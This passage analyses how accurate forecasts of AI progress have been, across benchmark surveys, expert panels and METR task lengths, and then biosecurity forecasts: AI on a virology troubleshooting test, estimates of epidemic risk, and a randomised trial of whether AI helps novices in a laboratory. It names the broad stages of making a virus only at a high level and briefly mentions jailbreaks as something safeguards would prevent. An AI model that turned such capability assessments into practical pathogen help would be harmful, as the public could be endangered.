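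The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, and their average score would have put them at about the third percentile of participants.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, enough to move a participant from the middle of the field to roughly the 84th percentile. Individual participants did not beat a simple extrapolation of recent trends or a forecast of "no change". The median did not beat the extrapolation either, and there was only weak evidence that it beat "no change".

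These baselines did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A client can conclude from the overall result that a panel's AI forecast should come with a trend line for comparison, but not that AI will stop improving.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk to trust. They found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. Giving more weight to the accurate participants would therefore have changed the group's long-run forecasts very little. Nobody yet knows which of the long-run forecasts are right, so short-run skill may still be useful over longer periods. The analysis scored people on nuclear weapons, climate and biology as well as AI, so it could have missed a connection that exists only within AI.

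The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Climate technology was slower than expected

In the same tournament, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times.

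In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate, which may help explain why the two groups did equally well overall. The experts may have expected faster progress because people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it. If so, the AI experts may have done better than superforecasters partly because optimism happened to be right in their field.

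Experts expected the AI results too late, but moving their climate forecasts earlier to correct for the same error would have made those forecasts worse. Carbon capture also requires somebody to finance and build each plant, whereas a single new AI model can raise a benchmark score on the day of its release.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and 421 took part. The research group Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

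| Benchmark | Best score when people answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

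Forecasters were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high on SWE-bench, and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. Epoch AI counts only Cybench as a clear miss, but it made that judgement when it listed the best OSWorld score as 66.3%. It later corrected that score to 72.6%, almost 13 points above the forecast.

The accurate median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because much of its accuracy came from people who had just seen the largest jump of the period. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The people who had already answered had a median forecast below 24% for the end of 2025, so, as *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out, AI had passed their forecast before 2025 began. Two-thirds of the ranked participants answered after the announcement, and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* says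 that later answers were generally more bullish.

The forecasters were less accurate outside the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by December 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The question was partly at fault, because its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the combined figure was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from Epoch AI's estimate would have given about $22 billion. Out-of-date information may therefore account for about two-fifths of the error.

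The forecasters, who follow AI closely, made the opposite mistake about public opinion and overestimated how much other people would worry about AI. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Participants who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later, so the benchmark results can't show which dates are right. This weakens an inference in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which suggests that the world is "naively" on track for 2030 because the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and their median date for such machines was 2030. Some participants with later dates may have expected scores to rise quickly without thinking that high scores bring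 such machines much closer.

### Hacking and biology in the 2025 survey

Cybench consists of problems from professional hacking competitions. The best score rose by 47 points in a year, and the median forecaster had expected 27. (Anthropic's model solved 32 of the 39 problems the company tested, which gives the 82%. The full benchmark has 40.)

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations participants had written and found two likely causes. Some participants reasoned from the difficulty of the problems and did not extend the recent trend in scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. This second group was forecasting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do, so their low answers might not mean they expected weak models.

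The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models:

| Risk category | Change in 2025 | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

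If the forecasters' probabilities were right and the three resolved questions were independent, all three would resolve yes about 12% of the time. The questions are related, so the three yes resolutions are only slight evidence that the probabilities were too low.

A 30% forecast is also not a bad one for a single event that happened. Epoch AI thinks it was too low mainly because people doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, and adds that GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard. But OpenAI first applied the high level to biology only as a precaution, so the outcome shows that the forecasters underestimated OpenAI's readiness to raise the level, and is weaker evidence that they underestimated how much models could help non-experts.

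For cybersecurity, the survey's participants gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold, the highest level. The survey had asked only about a rise of one level within one year, so there is no record of how likely participants thought a rise to Critical was.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

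Surveys like these question a new group each time, so it is hard to tell whether opinions have changed or only the respondents have. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, LEAP, surveys the same people repeatedly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts as the kind policymakers would consult, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

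For most quantities, panel members give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and explain their reasoning. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys. Experts' stated uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each account for about half of the total variation.

In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

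The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about a year later. An assisted proof settles this question, which allows substantial help, but not the one in the 2023 survey. An expert who gave 50% by 2030 has a Brier score of 0.25, and one who gave 10% has 0.81. One question isn't enough evidence to decide which experts to believe about other subjects, but a client who heard only the median would have missed that a large minority of the panel thought early success quite likely.

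The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the benchmark's hard section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

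A reader pointed out that this version of the test had only 15 problems. The earlier leading models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's forecast was equivalent to AI solving about two problems in 2026 and five by 2030. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% could have a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The same reader noted that the earlier leaders had together solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two. The forecast was certainly too low for the published score, but AI's programming ability may not have made five years of expected progress in a month.

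### How long a task AI can complete

The panel has also forecast a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks of different lengths, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. A result of three hours means the task would take a person three hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest such time was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The increase over those 18 days was more than four-fifths of what the median expert expected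 by the end of the year. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the year-end figure will probably exceed all three medians.

The experts' forecast had looked reasonable. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December implies doubling about every seven months, the rate METR reported in 2025 for the previous six years. Fitting a trend line to those six years would have produced much the same error. Trend lines are hard to beat, but forecasters still have to choose how far back to start them, and progress had been faster in the most recent part of the record.

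The panel's longer-term forecasts implied that progress would then slow sharply. The median expert gave an even chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would mean that task length doubled only every two or three years. Superforecasters expected less of a slowdown and gave 2028, while the public gave 2037. There may be good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on money or computing power, but a client should ask the experts for theirs, because their near-term and long-term answers in the same survey implied very different rates of progress.

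The survey defined artificial general intelligence as affordable AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, and left it to a majority of the panel to say when it exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. Based on the experts' later percentiles, it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

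### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The questions cover the whole year, so the organisers can't give final scores until it ends. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the 2025 survey, has published an interim check of her forecasts for 2026.

In January, Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence how long a software task AI could complete by the end of 2026 with a 50% success rate, an easier standard than the panel's 80%. Her median forecast was 24 hours, and the record at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes. By early March, she thought her forecast was clearly too low.

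She had also listed five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI would manage by the end of the year, and five harder ones to which she gave about 20%. On 13 August she judged their progress with help from two AI models:

| Subject | Task given about 80% | Status in August | Task given about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a new strategy game | Not done |
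| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not quite | Make a film good enough for a festival | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal from scratch | Arguable |

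Several AI systems had got full marks at the Olympiad in July. The journal paper was harder to judge. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, which she believed AI had mastered, but readers objected that AI agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. One of the two AI models rated it likely that AI had planned a birthday party somewhere without anybody reporting it, and the other did not.

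Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table alone is weaker evidence of faster progress than her conclusion suggests. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. In August, with more than four months left, it had managed about three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones. Cotra also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

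Her record shows that adjusting a forecast to offset the forecaster's last error can make it less accurate. In 2025 she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the survey, with FrontierMath the main exception. Lowering her 2026 forecasts for mathematics and software to compensate would have increased their error.

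## Forecasts of when AI would match expert virologists

When a panel dates an AI milestone too late, it has usually underestimated how fast AI will improve. The experts who misdated AI's success on a virology test may also have underestimated what AI could already do. Their forecasts appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which Bridget Williams, Luca Righetti and colleagues published in July 2025. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.)

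The institute questioned 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. It recruited the experts from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, and the rest in only one. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. According to TIME, participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025.

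### A date in the 2030s

The institute asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. It also asked about other AI capabilities, and most experts gave dates between 2030 and 2040 for the capabilities as a group.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, two to four months after participants answered, and the institute found that the model could match a group of top-performing virologists. Even a forecast of 2027 would have been well over a year too late.

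These dates are medians, so they don't show how likely each person thought an early pass was. Suppose that in January 2025 someone had a median of six years and thought AI equally likely to pass in any month, as long as it hadn't already. That person would have given a pass by the end of April about a 3% chance. Someone who was sure AI wouldn't pass before 2030 would have given it almost none. Because all 68 forecasts were of the same event, they provide only one piece of evidence.

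The institute thinks AI could probably also answer long written questions about biological threats well by then. This adds little evidence that the forecasting errors extend to other kinds of capability, because both forecasts concern written tests of language models.

### What the test measures

SecureBio built the test to capture virologists' tacit knowledge. Its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. It also left out general molecular biology and some material it considered too hazardous.

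SecureBio gave expert virologists questions from the areas where they said they were most competent, and they averaged 22.1%. The o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

The low human scores surprised SecureBio. The test's official answers are the consensus of a few virologists, so an expert who scored 22% disagreed with that consensus, or missed part of it, on most questions. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data contain the views of many specialists. It also found a few questions on which models consistently gave a different answer from the official one, and it doesn't assume that the models were wrong.

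SecureBio and AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on the test, report how several models compared with individual virologists:

| Model | Released | Share of virologists it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | October 2024 | 75% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 89% |
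| o3 | April 2025 | 94% |

AI had therefore passed the median virologist about ten months before the survey began. But the institute had asked when AI would match the best of five teams, a higher standard. TIME blurred the difference when it reported that most forecasters did not expect AI to "surpass human performance" on the test until after 2030. If that had been the question, they would have been predicting something that had already happened. The individual scores can't show whether o1, the best model in the table available during the survey, would also have matched the best team.

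According to the study's abstract, the researchers compared AI with teams only after seeing how important the experts considered the result. Participants had no team scores when they made their forecasts, so they had to predict how well the best team would do as well as how quickly AI would improve.

### What a pass does not show

Passing the test doesn't show that a beginner could use the model's advice. A beginner would have to get far enough into an experiment to encounter the problem, then describe it accurately, carry out the advice by hand and notice if the advice is wrong.

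SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions already takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring people to the point where they get stuck, and that the test covers the problems they are then most likely to fail on. This is plausible but needs testing in a laboratory. In a trial run in 2025, beginners with AI did not do significantly better than beginners with only the internet.

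*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. The Virology Capabilities Test mainly covers troubleshooting. The review also warns against estimating uplift from one benchmark or one kind of user. Someone working alone may get good advice but lack the manual skill to use it, while an organised group can give it to a member with laboratory training.

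SecureBio also points out that the test doesn't measure how hazardous a model is. The test covers standard methods that researchers use every day for beneficial work.

### Why the forecasts were late

Participants had no series of scores to extrapolate, because SecureBio did not publish its results until April 2025. Someone who had seen the first four rows of the table would have known that AI was already ahead of most individual virologists and still improving. The scores would have made a date after 2030 hard to defend, even for a comparison with teams. Forecasts of FrontierMath scores in the AI Digest survey were also much too low until people saw o3's result.

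The missing scores matter less if participants knew from experience what the models could do, but many biologists may not have known. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had worked on its test whether they used language models in their research, and all said no. Yet almost all thought that a model as good as they were at problems like those in the test would make them much more productive. These virologists were a different group from the institute's panel, but some panelists worked in similar laboratories.

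Unfamiliarity with AI probably doesn't fully explain the error. The institute had recruited some of its experts at workshops on AI and biosecurity, and the superforecasters also didn't expect the capabilities until about 2030. People who followed AI closely made a similar error in the AI Digest survey, where the median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biology risk level to high in 2025.

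TIME attributes the late dates to a poor understanding of the rate of AI progress, but the participants may instead have underestimated what AI could already do. An expert who thought in January 2025 that AI was far behind virologists could have given a date in the 2030s even with a realistic view of its rate of progress. The CIA made the same kind of mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb.

The forecasters may also have expected too much of the virologists. Someone who predicted that o3 would score 44% but that the best team would score 80% would have been almost exactly right about AI, yet years too late in predicting when it would match the team. The human scores surprised even SecureBio, which makes this explanation more likely, and the panel had less information than SecureBio about how people would do.

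Another possibility is that experts doubted AI could pass a test of practical knowledge before it had any practical skill. Virologists learn to troubleshoot by doing experiments, so they might reasonably have expected the test to require the same experience. But a model can learn what experienced people have written about failed experiments without handling a sample. Most experts' dates for different capabilities fell in the same decade, which is weak evidence for this explanation because it suggests that they did not expect AI to pass written tests much earlier than it gained the other capabilities.

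The institute could have separated some of these explanations by also asking participants what scores they expected from current models and the best team. A forecast date alone doesn't show whether an expert underestimated AI or overestimated virologists.

### How much a pass would raise the risk

The institute also asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. Participants gave this probability first with no assumptions about AI, then for thirteen scenarios in which AI reached some capability in early 2026. They also estimated the effect of safeguards in a scenario where AI had enabled many non-experts to make a living influenza virus.

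| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar.

Participants should have given a clearly higher risk for the influenza scenario than for the test. If half of non-experts could make a virus, AI would have removed a laboratory barrier that a written test leaves in place. Yet the median risk was 1.25% for the influenza scenario and 1.5% for the test. That difference may be noise, because few people can reliably distinguish such small probabilities. Perhaps participants took either result as a sign that AI had become very capable in general, and raised their estimates by a similar amount.

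Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would keep their models' weights private and prevent jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Major economies would also require companies that make custom DNA and other genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The median expert thought this combination would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

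The 0.4% figure applies to the influenza scenario, although it is sometimes quoted next to the 1.5%, as in the study's abstract. It is also conditional on governments and companies having adopted the measures, so it is not an estimate of the risk under weaker or partial safeguards.

Righetti reached similar figures in a separate report by modelling the steps of an attack. If AI increased the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add an expected 12,000 deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar medians. This agreement is only partly independent, because the reviewers could see Righetti's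 figures and Righetti also worked on the institute's study.

A commentary in AI Frontiers expects a much larger increase. It argues that a few hundred people from top virology programmes have had the necessary skills, while hundreds of millions could get them from AI, so the chance of a deliberate release would grow by "orders of magnitude". This would follow if using a model gave people a virologist's abilities, but the commentary accepts that no freely available model could yet make and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise. The experts forecast a fivefold increase, which suggests they expected a lack of manual skill, materials or motive to keep stopping most people.

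### Can the risk estimates be trusted?

A panel that misjudges when AI will match virologists on a test can still be right about the consequences, because the two questions require different knowledge. The date depended on AI models and on how well virologists would score, whereas the consequences depend more on attackers, laboratories and defences against disease, which biosecurity experts have studied for longer. Even so, their estimates may be unreliable, since earlier panels appear to have overestimated biological terrorism. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants' accuracy on resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of catastrophic risk.

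The mistake about the date makes the 1.5% harder to interpret. An expert who expected a pass in 2035 would probably have taken a pass in early 2026 as a sign of much faster progress in AI generally. But o3 may have passed largely because virologists found the test so hard, in which case 1.5% was too high.

The estimate could also be too low. AI passed about a year earlier than the scenario assumed, which gave people more time to misuse it and companies more time to build better models before 2028.

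Events are unlikely to show whether the annual risk of such an epidemic is 0.3% or 1.5%. Even 190 years without one would favour the lower figure by only about ten to one.

### Did the experts keep to 1.5%?

Consistent forecasters who learn that a condition has been met, and learn nothing else relevant, should adopt the estimate they gave for that case. Someone who put the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed must have given AI at most a 20% chance of passing by early 2026. If they gave it 10%, their estimate of the risk without a pass would be about 0.17%. The low overall estimate therefore depended partly on the belief that AI was unlikely to pass so soon. Once o3 had passed, that person should have moved most of the way to 1.5% or explained why the pass meant less than expected.

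TIME reported that recent developments could have made human-caused pandemics five times more likely than a year earlier. This assumed that the experts would change their estimates, but the institute had asked them about a hypothetical result and had not yet asked whether the real one had changed their minds. The institute told TIME that it planned to question the same experts again, which would take months.

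A later survey of different people suggests that the estimate did not rise to 1.5%. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, starting after o3 had passed the test. They asked about a slightly broader event in 2028, a human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was again 0.3%, and three-quarters of respondents gave 1% or less. Respondents answered again three months later, after learning that AI had helped beginners in a laboratory trial less than most of them had expected, and the median was 0.2%.

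Because the second survey used a different sample, it can't show whether any of the original experts changed their 1.5% estimate. Some of the new respondents may not have known about o3's result, and others may have thought the test was a poor guide to danger. Some may also have counted on safeguards, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both strengthened by July 2025. The original panel had expected strong safeguards to bring the risk close to 0.3%. Distinguishing these explanations would require the institute to ask the original 46 experts for new estimates, whether they knew that AI had passed the test, and which safeguards they assumed.

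## Forecasts of whether AI would help beginners in the laboratory

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test, but most of another group surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute overestimated how much AI would help beginners do practical biology. Active Site, a research non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, tested the second group's forecasts with a randomised controlled trial in the summer of 2025.

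### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After everyone had spent four hours learning to use AI, a statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block hazardous questions.

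Participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. For each of five tasks, they received a goal but no instructions, and could attempt it as often as they liked. Three "core" tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, here one that can't reproduce by itself. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

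The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people without AI did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). A difference of one person is far from statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

So few people succeeded that the trial could detect only a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given them about a 90% chance of a significant result. Given the success rate they saw without AI, their chance of detecting a rise to 12% was only about 36%, and their chance of detecting a rise to 17% was about 73%. Both are well below the 95% that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for safety studies. The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025,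 but weak evidence against a doubling of the success rate.

### Signs of help on individual tasks

AI users did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

| Task | Completed with internet alone | Completed with internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
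| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences is significant in the full sample. The difference in growing cells came closest, with a p-value of 0.059, meaning that an advantage this large would appear about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (80% against 63%) and significant. AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. But these results all concern the same task, and Hong and colleagues made so many comparisons that a few were likely to favour AI by chance.

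They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of these the completion rate was higher among AI users. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. A statistical model that allows for this put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

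After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. AI probably helped a little, but the data are also consistent with no help at all.

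### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of each group would complete all three core tasks. The table shows their median forecasts.

| | Internet alone | Internet plus AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
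| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The overall forecast of 12% for people without AI was not clearly wrong. If their true success rate was 12%, a group of 76 would have five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The forecasts for AI users were much worse. Even if the true rate was the superforecasters' 16%, a group of 77 would have four or fewer successes less than 0.5% of the time.

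Superforecasters came closest to both results, and virologists were furthest away. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so they don't establish that a forecasting record matters more than knowledge of virology. The smallest p-value, 0.065, came from comparing the virologists' forecasts for AI users with everyone else's. Parry and colleagues also resampled the forecasters at random many times, and in more than three-quarters of the samples the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest. The researchers call this order robust, but it may not have held in almost a quarter of the samples.

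The ranking also depends on whether forecasters are judged on predicting beginners' ability or the uplift from AI. Virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, but their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, almost exactly the trial's combined estimate for the core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling, and those of the whole group imply a factor of 2.25. All three ratios lie within the trial's wide interval, so the trial can't show who predicted uplift best.

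Superforecasters may also have done well simply because they tend to expect less change, as they did in the 2022 tournament, and low forecasts happened to be right in this trial.

Hong and colleagues also overestimated how many participants would succeed, even though they had consulted experts and run pilot tests. The success rates they assumed when planning the trial were higher than the forecasters' overall medians for both groups. They had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from an experienced colleague, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Virologists may have been too optimistic because the beginners they know have a supervisor to ask, while the trial's participants had nobody to ask.

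Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters generally overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments, so the error may have little to do with AI.

### How the result changed estimates of epidemic risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Their median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Among the 15 who had predicted the result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

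Forecasters who had expected AI to help more had good reason to lower their estimates after the trial. But the whole change can't be attributed to the trial, because they had also seen each other's answers and three more months of news. Their estimates also moved closer together, which could reflect either learning or conformity.

Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial with newer models got a different result. The median forecast was 0.7% if 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore roughly double the estimated risk, so these forecasters, like the institute's earlier panel, seem to expect other obstacles to stop most attackers.

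If a later trial finds a fivefold uplift and the same people still say 0.2%, a client should ask them what has changed.

### Manual skill or bad advice?

The result revived the dispute over whether beginners mainly lack information or practical skill. Some thought it confirmed that tacit knowledge matters, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had long argued that skill is the main barrier, applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She writes that beginners can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even perfect instructions don't give them the skill to carry out the work or adapt it to local conditions. She adds that some knowledge is held collectively by a team and is lost when its members separate. Hong and colleagues tested only people working alone on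 separate tasks, with equipment and materials provided, so even a large uplift in their trial would not have shown that AI could help someone build a weapon.

Some of the trial's evidence fits her view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. People who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to find it less helpful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped, which was much the same mistake the forecasters made.

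But participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although models can examine photographs of experiments. Writing for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author, warns that the trial measured both what the models could do and how well beginners could use them. It could therefore underestimate what beginners might achieve as they become more familiar with AI.

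In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published evidence that the lack of uplift was partly due to the models themselves (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Part of this task is planning that people can do entirely on a computer, so a good model should be able to help with it.

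Sixty of the 77 AI users requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so the other 44 seemed to have a sound plan but not the manual skill to carry it out.

The notebooks suggested otherwise. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 had made a wrong choice in their last attempt, and that four others had made a different planning mistake. This left 29 people whose plan could have worked:

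| | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI users with a plan that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Those who completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

The models had often given wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed this too, but their count of correct choices greatly understated the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that future trials could show greater uplift.

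If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the group that used the internet alone. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

Manual skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed anyway. Only 18% of the AI group produced a virus, so better advice on the DNA task alone could not have raised the success rate for all three core tasks above 18%, unless it also left people more time for the virus. Even a rate of 18% would have been below the forecasters' 27%.

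Correct advice from newer models does not yet show that beginners would succeed with it. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology makes the general point in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026). For example, a model's ability to find errors planted in published laboratory instructions does not show that it can help someone whose experiment has failed.

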